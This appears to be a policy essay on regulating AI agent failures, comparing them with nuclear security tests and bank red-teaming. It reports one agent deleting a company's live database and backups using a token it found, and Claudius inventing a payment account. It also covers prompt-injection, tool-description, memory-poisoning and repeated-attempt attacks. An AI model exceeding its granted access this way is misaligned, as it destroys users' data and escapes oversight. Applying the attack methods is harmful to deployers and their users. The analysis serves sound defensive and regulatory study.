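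The limits failed in the case of Jack Teixeira, an airman who posted classified documents on the chat service Discord in 2022 and 2023. Teixeira maintained computers for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard and had access to a top-secret network. The Air Force's inspector general pointed out that such specialists need access to the system but not to the intelligence stored on it. Many people in the unit did not distinguish between the two kinds of access, according to Nextgov's *USAF cracks down on 'need to know' violations* (2023).

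Teixeira's colleagues had noticed problems, but CBS News reported that members of the unit failed to take proper action after at least four security incidents. The inspector general listed their intentional failure to report concerns among the main factors behind the leak, according to Benjamin's *Air Force Inspector General Releases Report on Discord Leaks* (2023). The Air Force disciplined 15 people, and a court sentenced Teixeira to 15 years in prison in 2024.

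A better background investigation might have kept Teixeira out, but even without one, the unit had several later chances to stop the leak. Technical limits could have kept Teixeira, a computer technician, from opening intelligence reports, and he could have lost that access if a single colleague had reported everything they knew.

### Mandated attack tests

The U.S. Code's *Security evaluations* requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to test the guards at nuclear plants with a mock attack at least once every three years, and to mitigate conflicts of interest in those tests. Before September 2001, the NRC tested each plant this way about once every eight years.

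The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how its mock-attack inspections worked in 2025. Inspectors toured the plant, studied its defences and rehearsed attacks on a model of the site. Active-duty members of the US Special Operations Command helped them write scenarios aimed at possible weaknesses. A mock attack force then tried to reach a full target set and simulate its destruction, using electronic equipment instead of live weapons. A second team of guards protected the plant during the exercise.

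The NRC ran 33 of these exercises in 2025, including those at one nuclear fuel facility. It rated 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective. In a marginal exercise, the attackers destroy part of a target set before the guards stop them. Between 2018 and 2025, the NRC rated eight exercises ineffective, with no more than two in any year. It classed all eight as findings of "very low" security significance, its mildest category. That seems lenient for a failure of the main thing the exercise tests. Plants must still put temporary protection in place for any serious weakness until they fix it permanently.

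Plants did much worse in the 1990s. By 1998, according to Lyman, 27 of the 57 plants tested had failed to stop the mock attackers from causing a simulated meltdown, even though owners had strengthened security in advance. The NRC cancelled the programme that summer and reinstated it after dissenting staff went to the press. The exercises and the design basis threat have changed since, so the two failure rates are not strictly comparable, but the drop is large enough to suggest that security improved.

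In April 2026 the commissioners decided that the NRC will stop running its own mock attacks after the 2026–2028 cycle and instead observe one that each plant conducts. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) told NRC staff to plan the change by June 2028. Until then, plants will have a larger role in writing the scenarios, although the NRC keeps the right to approve them. The NRC expects its revised security inspections to need about half as many resources as before (*Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program*, 2026).

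The commissioners also approved a new way of describing the results. NRC staff had argued that labels such as "ineffective" encourage a win-or-lose mentality and that exercises should focus on finding and correcting weaknesses, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*. In a Union of Concerned Scientists statement, Lyman compared an exercise run by the plant to "a professional wrestling match" (*US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence*, 2026).

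The staff's point about learning is fair, since an operator that fears a bad grade has reason to hide its plant's weak spots. But an operator that chooses its own attackers can get a good result by choosing weak ones. Outsiders would struggle to detect this if the NRC stopped publishing the number of failures, which is almost all they can see now.

European banks face a similar duty to test their defences against hackers. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires "threat-led penetration tests", in which testers break into a financial firm as a real criminal group or hostile state might. This is a form of red-teaming, which AI developers also use. Supervisors decide which firms must take part, generally choosing banks whose failure would endanger the financial system, along with major payment firms, exchanges and clearing houses.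 Each must run a test at least every three years unless its supervisor sets a different interval.

A test begins with an outside intelligence company researching who would want to attack the bank and how those attackers usually operate. The testers turn this research into scenarios, so each bank gets its own threat model, whereas the NRC writes one for the whole industry. The largest banks must always hire outside testers. Other firms can use their own staff if the supervisor agrees, but must bring in outsiders for every third test.

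The testers spend at least 12 weeks attacking the live systems that run the bank's critical services. Only a small control team at the bank knows about the test, so the security staff respond as they would to a real intrusion. A real attacker might spend a year looking for a way in, so if the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a working password. This lets the test also cover what an intruder could do once inside.

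Afterwards the testers and defenders go through the attack together. The bank sends its supervisor a summary of the findings and a plan that gives the causes of the weaknesses and the order in which it will fix them. The law does not require the bank to publish any of this. The supervisor issues an attestation that the test followed the rules, and authorities in other EU countries can accept the attestation instead of requiring another test. The attestation does not certify that the bank is secure, and the test has no pass mark.

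### Confidential reporting

The NRC publishes only the number and general severity of security findings at nuclear plants, because details of the weaknesses could help an attacker. Congress receives a fuller, non-public version. By contrast, Waymo's recall report publicly described exactly what was wrong with its cars.

The public figures still give some idea of where the problems are. Of the 61 security findings at power plants in 2025, 41 came from cybersecurity inspections. Two violations were serious enough for stronger enforcement, but the public report does not describe them.

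The government also gives the plants information. NRC specialists collect reports of threats around the clock and send warnings to selected plants, according to the NRC's *Threat Assessment*. A plant owner depends on the government to learn what terrorists are planning, whereas a carmaker can usually find the cause of a fault in its own data.

### Controls on who may obtain the technology

Guards at a plant cannot stop a foreign government from buying nuclear technology and misusing it at home. Recalls would not work either, because a buyer who wants a bomb will not return the equipment. In the 1970s, the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and his network later sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

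Export controls are meant to prevent this before the sale. Under Department of Energy rules known as Part 810, American companies can share most civilian nuclear know-how with approved countries, but need specific permission for the rest. The United States has similarly restricted exports of advanced AI chips. A separate law restricts foreign ownership of American reactors.

Both sets of nuclear controls became looser in 2026. The government added a Southeast Asian country to the approved list, and the NRC moved to lift the ownership limits for investors from India and the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis. Such lists are easy to administer because officials judge a country once instead of every buyer. They work less well when a buyer in an approved country passes the technology on.

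### When the method works

Security regulation works only if someone can describe the adversary in enough detail to plan against it. The NRC could study terrorist cells and past truck bombs, but in 2003 the same method led its analysts to leave out attacks from the air, because they had found few cases of terrorists attacking a fixed site that way. The September 11 hijackers had used airliners as weapons only two years earlier. Lyman says that the NRC still does not require plants to defend against drones. Threat models based on past attacks will tend to lag behind inventive attackers, so regulators have to revise them often.

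The assets also have to be worth the expense of protecting them. By 2006, the nuclear industry estimated that its security improvements since September 2001 had cost more than $1.2 billion across 65 sites, or over $18 million per site. That expense is easier to justify for a reactor near a city than for a small shop's computer. Cheaper products need lighter duties that fall mostly on the maker. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act takes this approach to products with digital components.

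How much a test reveals depends on how good the testers are. If they break in, they have found a real weakness. If they fail, the defences may be strong, or the testers may have lacked the skill, time or tools of a real attacker. Advance warning can also distort the results. At one mock attack that GAO observed, a lapse in protecting the scenario may have let the plant's guards know what was coming and perform better than they otherwise would have.

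Finally, regulators need legal authority to keep secrets, and someone independent must be able to see them. GAO reported that secrecy made it difficult for the NRC to reassure the public about plant security. The NRC dropped weapons from its threat model after the industry complained, and the public learned of this only because GAO's auditors could read the restricted documents and publish an unclassified account.

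## Which agent failures can be treated as product defects?

Product-defect regulation best suits agent failures that are ordinary faults, because nobody is trying to cause them and the maker usually wants them fixed. But it suits some faults much better than others. A wrong charge or a deleted database is easy to recognise, and someone can usually find the cause. It is much harder to tell whether an agent has negotiated a contract badly.

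*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects several examples of failures. OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Air Canada's chatbot, a simpler system than an agent, wrongly told a customer that they could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered it to pay damages. In another case, Tom's Hardware reports that Claude, acting as an agent to renumber pages, deleted a law professor's entire syllabus and a year of lecture notes (*Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*).

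### Anthropic's shop

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of an agent's everyday mistakes. In 2025, it worked with the testing company Andon Labs to have its Claude Sonnet 3.7 model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, while people restocked the fridge.

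The shop lost money. The steepest drop came when Claudius bought many metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid, because it quoted prices without checking costs. Customers talked it into discounts and free goods. It offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all its customers. It also ignored an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online.

Claudius also made up facts. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had invented. It also claimed to have signed a contract in person at the address of the cartoon family the Simpsons.

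Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. Claudius could now see what each item had cost, and its instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. The business largely stopped having weeks with a loss, and it opened shops in New York and London. Product-defect regulation should work roughly this way, with people noticing a fault, finding a likely cause and changing the design. But Anthropic changed the model, instructions and tools over the same period, so nobody can tell exactly how much each change helped.

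Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, partly to stop Claudius giving so much away. Discounts then fell by about 80%, but the new agent tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, which also cost the shop revenue. A regulator that measured the failure rate by discounts alone would have missed this lost revenue. It would also have needed a count of requests to tell how much of the fall in discounts came from customers, who had begun to tire of asking for deals.

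The newer version did badly among people determined to fool it. In November 2025 Anthropic lent it to the *Wall Street Journal*, whose reporters tested it in their newsroom for three weeks. It started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*. One reporter showed it forged board minutes suspending the chief executive's power to approve deals. Gardhouse and colleagues put the loss at more than $1,000 and add that the agent gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The reporter's own account, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished, describes the business as bankrupt.

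The newsroom trial shows that an agent can get much better at honest business and remain easy to cheat. It does not show that new defences against manipulation would fail, because Anthropic had not added any. The shop's losses to honest customers were a poor guide to what a dishonest customer could take, because a dishonest customer chooses requests that exploit the agent.

### A deleted database

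In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses*, the founder, Jer Crane, had given the agent a routine task in a staging environment, a practice area separate from the live system. When a login credential didn't match, the agent looked for a way around the problem and found an access token in an unrelated file. The token allowed any operation, including deletion.

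The agent used the token on an older interface at Railway, the company that hosted the database. That interface lacked a safety check that Railway's newer tools have. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's post on Railway's blog, reproduces the command, a single request that carried the token and named the storage volume to delete. The backups were on the same volume, so the request deleted them too. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Railway later recovered the data.

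More than one product failed here. The agent used a credential that nobody had given it for the task, and Railway's interface deleted the data immediately with no way to undo it. A court applying the risk-utility test would easily find a safer design for the interface, because Railway's own dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway has now added the same delay to the interface. The delay protects Railway's customers when another agent or a human programmer makes this mistake, but it doesn't stop the agent from using whatever credentials it finds.

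The agent's behaviour is harder to classify. GPT-5.6 Sol had similarly copied credentials without permission to keep a data pipeline running, and OpenAI called that misaligned behaviour. The missing delay at Railway was a design fault however the agent's behaviour is classified.

A short incident report can easily leave out these details. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, includes an AI-generated summary that attributes the deletion to the agent misinterpreting a routine task. The summary omits the token and the old interface, the two things an engineer would most want to fix.

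### What a failure rate can show

A failure rate tells a regulator how often to expect harm in ordinary use, but measuring a low rate takes a very large number of tasks. As with other products, n independent tasks without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate p is below about 3/n. This "rule of three" comes from setting the chance of such a clean record to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

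Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

To show that an agent fails in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks, testers need 300,000 tasks without a failure. If one task fails, they need about 474,000 in total. At 1,000 tasks a day, 300,000 tasks take ten months. A provider whose agent handles a million tasks a day reaches that number in about seven hours, but someone still has to check whether each task succeeded.

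The tasks also have to be independent and resemble real use. If an agent tidies the same kind of folder 300,000 times, its record is weak evidence about what it will do with an unusual folder.

Testing alone is an impractical way to show that very rare failures are rare enough. Rabanser and colleagues cite an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which would take three billion hours without such an error to demonstrate. Aircraft engineers can instead combine the known failure rates of separate parts, much as nuclear engineers do for pumps and generators. A language model has no comparable parts with known failure rates.

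Failure rates for single steps can also make an agent look better than it is. If a task needs k steps and the agent gets each one right with probability r, it completes the whole task with probability rᵏ. With 99% reliability per step and 50 steps, that is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

or about 60%. For 100 steps it is 37%. An agent that should complete 90% of its 50-step tasks needs to get each step right about 99.8% of the time.

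This calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that the agent never corrects an error. Agents often notice that a command has failed and try something else, so they may do better than the calculation predicts. They may also do worse if an early wrong assumption spoils several later steps. Rabanser and colleagues list the growth of errors over long runs as an open research question. For now, a regulator would do better to measure reliability on whole tasks than to calculate it from single steps.

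In the example, 40% of tasks fail, but most of those failures might also be harmless. If the PocketOS agent had stopped at the mismatched credential, its task would have failed and nobody would have lost anything. Product-defect regulation mainly addresses harmful failures, and the acceptable failure rate depends on whether someone checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with a 90% success rate can be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its output but unacceptable if it acts alone.

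### Does reliability rise with capability?

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested whether more capable agents are also more dependable. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web searches, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the team used 26 airline tasks from it, such as changing a booking.

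Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed the format of the data, and asked the agents how confident they were in their answers. They used the results to calculate twelve measures, grouped into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

Their measure of outcome consistency shows why a success rate is not enough. If an agent succeeds on a share q of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is (2q − 1)². Out of five attempts, five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. An agent that always fails the same tasks is easier to manage than one that fails unpredictably, because its user can learn which tasks not to give it.

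Reliability rose with capability, but slowly. On the Princeton team's public dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 17% for the weakest model to 80% for the strongest, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA, although the newest models made small gains on τ-bench.

The contrast between accuracy and reliability is less stark than the team's summary suggests, because the two are on different scales and reliability started high. The most accurate model's gap from a perfect score is about a quarter of the least accurate model's, and the most reliable model's gap is less than half of the least reliable model's. The six most accurate models are also the six most reliable. A regulator could reasonably expect better models to be more reliable, but should not infer how reliable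 a model is from its accuracy.

Some aspects of reliability improved much more than others. Recent models are better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate. But on GAIA they have not become noticeably better at predicting which tasks they will fail. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, yet its user gets no warning before a failure. Merely rewording the instructions also made many models perform worse, even though they coped well with broken tools.

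The overall score excludes safety because an average can hide rare disasters. The newest models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. But the τ-bench sample is far too small to reveal much about rare harm. By the rule of three, even a perfect record on 26 different tasks would show only that the failure rate is below about 11%. Repeating the same tasks five times adds some information, but much less than new tasks would.

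The severity scale is also crude for a regulator's purposes. An AI judge grades each violation, and one in the top category, which includes data loss, counts as much as four in the lowest. Most owners of a database would consider its deletion worse than four minor errors.

The tests also had faults. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used only the other 26. Four readers then noticed that the team's consistency formula scored any task with mixed results as zero, and the team corrected it. The team also discovered that agents could access GAIA's answers, sometimes by going straight to a website that hosted them. If a regulator based a conformity assessment on a public benchmark, an agent might pass by looking up the answers.

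Rabanser and colleagues believe that tests like theirs could have identified the weaknesses behind the Replit and Operator incidents before release. That seems likely for Operator, since a tester can check directly whether an agent asks before buying. But their evidence is a table matching past incidents to measures, and they did not run the tests on those products.

### Counting failures in real use

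The first difficulty in measuring failure rates outside the laboratory is finding out how many tasks agents attempt. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data-security vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker. That record would be terrible if agents had attempted 100,000 tasks, but excellent if they had attempted a billion.

The provider's records may show how often an agent ran, but the deployer or a customer usually discovers that a refund was wrong. Calculating a failure rate requires both pieces of information. NHTSA could ask Waymo for both, because one company ran the whole service. For agents, a regulator would probably have to require providers and deployers to share their records.

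They would also need to agree on the unit for measuring failure rates. Suppose an agent does 10,000 tasks of 50 steps each and causes harm ten times. That is one harmful failure per 1,000 tasks, or one per 50,000 steps. Both figures are correct, but a provider would prefer to advertise the second because it makes the agent look safer.

Counts are also unreliable when the cases are too different to add together. The OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) puts Anthropic's office shops and the newsroom trial into one entry, and its summary attributes the losses to manipulation by users. But Claudius underpriced metal cubes because it hadn't checked what they cost. Anyone using such entries to estimate the rate of ordinary faults would first have to separate those faults from manipulation.

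### Open-ended tasks

For many tasks, it is unclear what counts as a failure. In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition doesn't carry over directly to agents, because applying it requires agreement on what counts as a failure, a known mix of tasks and fixed operating conditions, and engineers have none of these for agents.

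Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance. It has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, so no single allocation is clearly correct. An accuracy score would mostly measure agreement with whoever wrote the reference answers. This will matter for the AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be accurate.

Regulators can avoid much of this problem by counting specific harmful outcomes instead of judging the whole task. NHTSA looks at whether a Waymo drove unsafely, not whether it took the best route. For a housing agent, a regulator could count applications it lost, payments it sent to the wrong person and nonexistent documents it cited. The Princeton team's safety tests work this way, with rules against charging the wrong amount or changing a booking without the customer's agreement.

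A list of forbidden outcomes will miss failures that nobody anticipated. During the second phase of the shop experiment, an employee asked Claudius for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and its chief executive were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Few people would have thought to test for this. Post-market surveillance is meant to collect reports of such failures, which a regulator can then add to the list.

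Regulators also have to decide whether to count unsafe actions as defects when they happen to end well. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline agent that skips the identity check for a caller who turns out to be the real account holder. The customer gets the right booking, but the next caller might be a thief. Product regulation already covers near misses. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars over their behavior around school buses without reporting any collisions. The same approach would make sense for agents, especially because near misses are more common than disasters and so give a usable failure rate sooner.

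### When the agent changes

An agent's measured failure rate applies to the version that was tested. Model providers release updates frequently, and Rabanser and colleagues note that even a small change to an agent's instructions can alter its behaviour. The websites, databases and tools it uses also change, so its failure rate may shift even if the provider doesn't update it.

An agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day would need a month to complete the 300,000 tasks without a failure that are required to show a failure rate below 1 in 100,000. If its provider updates it every month, the next version would replace it just as it reached that total. A hospital's specialised agent that does 50 tasks a day would need more than 16 years. For such an agent, the regulator would have to accept a weaker guarantee or rely on evidence from similar agents elsewhere.

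Detecting that an update has made an agent worse is easier than proving that either version is safe. If the old version failed once in 10,000 tasks, a regulator would expect about ten failures in 100,000. If the failure rate had not changed, the chance of the new version failing 20 or more times in 100,000 tasks would be only about 1 in 300. Providers can also limit the harm from a bad update by releasing it to a small share of users first and comparing their results with everyone else's.

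An update therefore weakens the earlier evidence but doesn't make it worthless. New tools are a bigger problem. An agent that has read a million emails without incident has no record of making payments, so adding a payment tool calls for new tests of that tool and of combinations, such as reading an invoice and then paying it.

### Cheaper surveillance and recall

Some of this work is easier for software than for cars. A carmaker often depends on owners to describe what went wrong and to bring the vehicle in for repair. An agent's provider or deployer can log every command the agent sends, search millions of runs for the same error, and replace a faulty version remotely. Railway, for example, applied the delay on deletions to all its customers with a single change to its interface.

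Logs can show that an agent deleted a folder, but perhaps not whether the user wanted to keep it. If the agent reads email, its logs also contain private messages, so a regulator would have to restrict who can see them. A remote update can deliver a repair only after someone has found one that works. Waymo updated its whole fleet in under two weeks, but its cars kept passing school buses.

The easiest repairs to check are often outside the model. Retraining an agent to be more careful with files might change its behaviour elsewhere, and confirming a very low failure rate would take hundreds of thousands of tasks. Railway's 48-hour delay is ordinary code that engineers can check with a few tests, and it works no matter why the agent sent the command. For lost data, regulators would probably achieve more by requiring a way to undo deletions than by demanding proof that the agent almost never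 deletes data by mistake. A delay is less practical for emails and payments, because holding each one for two days would make the agent much less useful, so regulators still need to know how often the agent gets those wrong.

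## Which agent failures need to be treated as attacks?

Regulators need to treat an agent failure as an attack when someone causes it on purpose. That person can search for an input that makes the agent fail, then use it repeatedly, including on other copies of the same agent, so regulators can learn little about the danger from the agent's record in ordinary use. The attacker may be an outsider who plants text for the agent to read, tampers with its tools or steals its login credentials, or, in cases of misuse, the agent's own user.

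### How the attacks work

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads in the same form. A conventional program can keep commands separate from the data it processes. An agent's model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email as one run of text, and has to infer which parts to obey. Training models to ignore orders in emails makes attacks fail more often but doesn't create a firm boundary. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes prompt injection as a structural feature of these systems rather than a fixable bug. That seems right about the model, though other software can still limit what a hijacked agent can do.

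Attackers can also plant text where the user never looks. Chu (2026) explains in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that an agent learns what a tool does from a written description, where a dishonest toolmaker can hide instructions. The toolmaker might also supply a harmless tool and change it once people trust it, so a check before sale would miss the change. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) call this a "rug-pull" in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*.

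Some agents keep notes between sessions, so a document an agent reads today can leave a false note that misleads it weeks later in an unrelated task. In one experiment Chu cites, attackers who could only send queries to an agent got false entries into its memory 98.2% of the time.

An attacker who steals an agent's credentials doesn't need to fool the model. The token that the PocketOS agent found in an unrelated file would have let a human intruder delete the same database.

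In misuse, the user only has to get past the model's refusals, and the possible harm grows with the agent's abilities. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes an outside test in which OpenAI's model tried to break into real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws. The model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested whether a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 with weakened safety training could run a simulated social media campaign to depress turnout for a candidate. That version scored 29.5 out of 32, while the fully trained model refused the task. By a product regulator's usual measures, the agents that completed these tasks worked well, and making them more reliable would also help criminals.

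### Repeated attempts

Tests of agents usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured this rate in a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models.

The organisers built 41 scenarios around everyday jobs such as sorting email, fixing code and handling bookings. In each one, the attacker could write one piece of the material the agent would read. For instance, the attacker might use a marketing email to try to make the agent mark an urgent message about a contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, the attack also had to leave no clue in the agent's reply. In the email example, the user would see a normal summary of the inbox and miss the deadline.

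Attackers succeeded against every model, from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures understate how often attackers took control, because a successful attempt also had to pass a test for concealment. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only around half of those passed the test.

A success rate of 0.5% sounds low until someone repeats the attack. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

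1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.005, the chance is 39% after 100 attempts and 99% after 1,000. Sending 1,000 emails costs almost nothing.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. It overstates the danger when some tasks are much harder to attack than others. Opus 4.5 failed about 60 times in 12,000 attempts. If those failures had been spread randomly across the 37 scenarios used for the main results, they would have affected about 30, but they affected only 13. Participants didn't spread their efforts evenly, which may explain part of the gap. As a simpler example, suppose an attack never works in half of all scenarios and works 1% of the time in the rest. The average success rate is still 0.5%, but there is only about a 50% chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts at a randomly chosen scenario succeeds.

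The formula understates the danger once an attacker has found an attack that works. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks, those that had worked against a Claude or GPT model worked against the same model again at least half the time. An attacker who repeats a successful attack on Opus 4.5 can therefore expect it to be about a hundred times more likely to succeed than the average attempt.

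The attacker can then use the same text on other people's agents. If it worked half the time everywhere, sending it to 1,000 inboxes would compromise about 500 agents. The real number would probably be lower, because people set up their agents differently. But attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 also succeeded 44–81% of the time against the other models, and one group of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

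The success rate also depends on who is attacking. Dziemian and colleagues counted every attempt, including beginners' first guesses, and a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. Participants also had more information than most real attackers, because they could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their figures as an upper bound on what an attacker can do in a single turn, but that is too strong, because a more skilled attacker with the same information might do better.

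### Attackers who respond to defences

Security planners have often tried to estimate the risk of an attack with the formula

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

One formula for the risk of an attack is threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the probability that someone attacks, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. The US Department of Homeland Security used methods based on this formula to set priorities for protecting infrastructure. Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, criticised it in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks* (2008).

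The formula treats threat as a fixed property of a target. That works for storms, because protecting a building doesn't change the chance that a storm hits it. Attackers look for weak targets, so the probability that they attack one target depends on how well the defender has protected both it and the other possible targets.

Suppose a company has one agent that makes payments and another that handles customer records. A successful attack on the payment agent would cost $1 million, and one on the records agent would cost $900,000. Either attack has a 50% chance of success. Every past attacker targeted the payment agent, so the company sets the threat at 1 for that agent and 0 for the records agent. The formula gives a risk of $500,000 for the payment agent and zero for the records agent.

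The company therefore spends its whole security budget on the payment agent, cutting the chance of a successful attack there to 10%. If the attacker kept targeting that agent, the expected loss would fall by $400,000, to $100,000. But an attacker who notices the change will go after the records, where the expected loss is $450,000, so the company has reduced its risk by only $50,000.

Cox also showed that multiplying averages gives the wrong answer when the quantities rise and fall together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that criminals have discovered a flaw in an agent. If they have, they will attack and succeed. Otherwise they won't attack, and would fail if they did. Threat and vulnerability both average 50%, so the formula gives a 25% chance of a successful attack, but the true chance is 50%. Cox also objected that the three numbers are ambiguous and depend heavily on the judgement of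 whoever supplies them.

Game theory can include the attacker's choice. The defender decides where to spend, knowing that the attacker will see the defences and pick the best target. The defender therefore looks for the spending plan that minimizes the expected loss from the attacker's best option. If protection costs the same for both agents, the company in the example could cut an attack's chance of success to 30% for each. The attacker would then target the payments agent, for an expected loss of $300,000 instead of $450,000. Qi and colleagues use this minimax problem to define security for AI.

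A game-theoretic model still requires assumptions about what attackers want and what they can see. These are easier to make about thieves than about a hostile government or a bored teenager. Cox's objection also applies less to mass attacks. Criminals who send the same email to millions of inboxes don't pick each target carefully, so the number of successes may be steady enough for an insurer or regulator to measure, though the figure would go out of date when someone found a more effective email.

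Another response is to leave out the likelihood of an attack and report how often attacks succeed after a stated number of attempts. A regulator then doesn't have to guess whether anyone will try. Cox's point that attackers switch targets still applies, so the tests need to cover every task an attacker could choose.

### Results by number of attempts

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reported two kinds of test. The first used 1,804 fixed attacks that the company Gray Swan had selected from those made by participants in its competition. The second used Shade, an attack program that improves with practice. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then let it make 200 attempts at each scenario against the newer models.

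| Model | Fixed attacks, success within 1 try | Within 10 tries | Within 15 tries | Coding scenarios Shade broke in 200 tries | The same, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 31 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 did best on the fixed attacks. The strongest model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, failed within 15 tries 9.2% of the time, and most others failed between 24% and 53% of the time. Yet Shade succeeded in as many scenarios against Fable 5.1 as against its predecessor, and in more than against Opus 5. Shade had many more tries and had practised on the same scenarios, so the two tests aren't directly comparable. But a regulator who saw only the fixed-attack results might think Anthropic had nearly solved the problem.

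Anthropic warns that fixed tests can give a false sense of security. It also notes that Shade has advantages most real attackers lack, since they don't know the exact setup and they risk detection with each attempt. But Shade practised only against older models, whereas a real attacker could practise against Fable 5.1.

The last column shows the effect of probes, which inspect incoming material for planted instructions. For Fable 5.1, they cut the share of successful attempts from 9.3% to 2.1%, a fall of 78%, but the number of scenarios that Shade broke fell by only 42%. With probes in place, an attacker needs many more attempts, but one who keeps trying still gets through in nearly half the scenarios.

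Results also depend on how the agent works. The technology site VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model controlled a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the chance would have reached that level after eight. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

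Models have become harder to hijack since 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition held that year in which nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. A selection of their attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time on most models within ten tries. Attacks hidden in outside material succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for attacks the user typed directly.

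More capable models are not consistently harder to hijack. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation, possibly due to chance, between models' resistance to attacks and their scores on a test of difficult science questions. In July 2026, Anthropic tested browser agents without safeguards and measured attack success rates of 29.7% against Mythos 5, 3.7% against Opus 5 and 0.9% against Sonnet 5. Rabanser and colleagues found that ordinary reliability does tend to rise with capability, so a regulator can't substitute reliability tests for tests of resistance to attacks, or the reverse.

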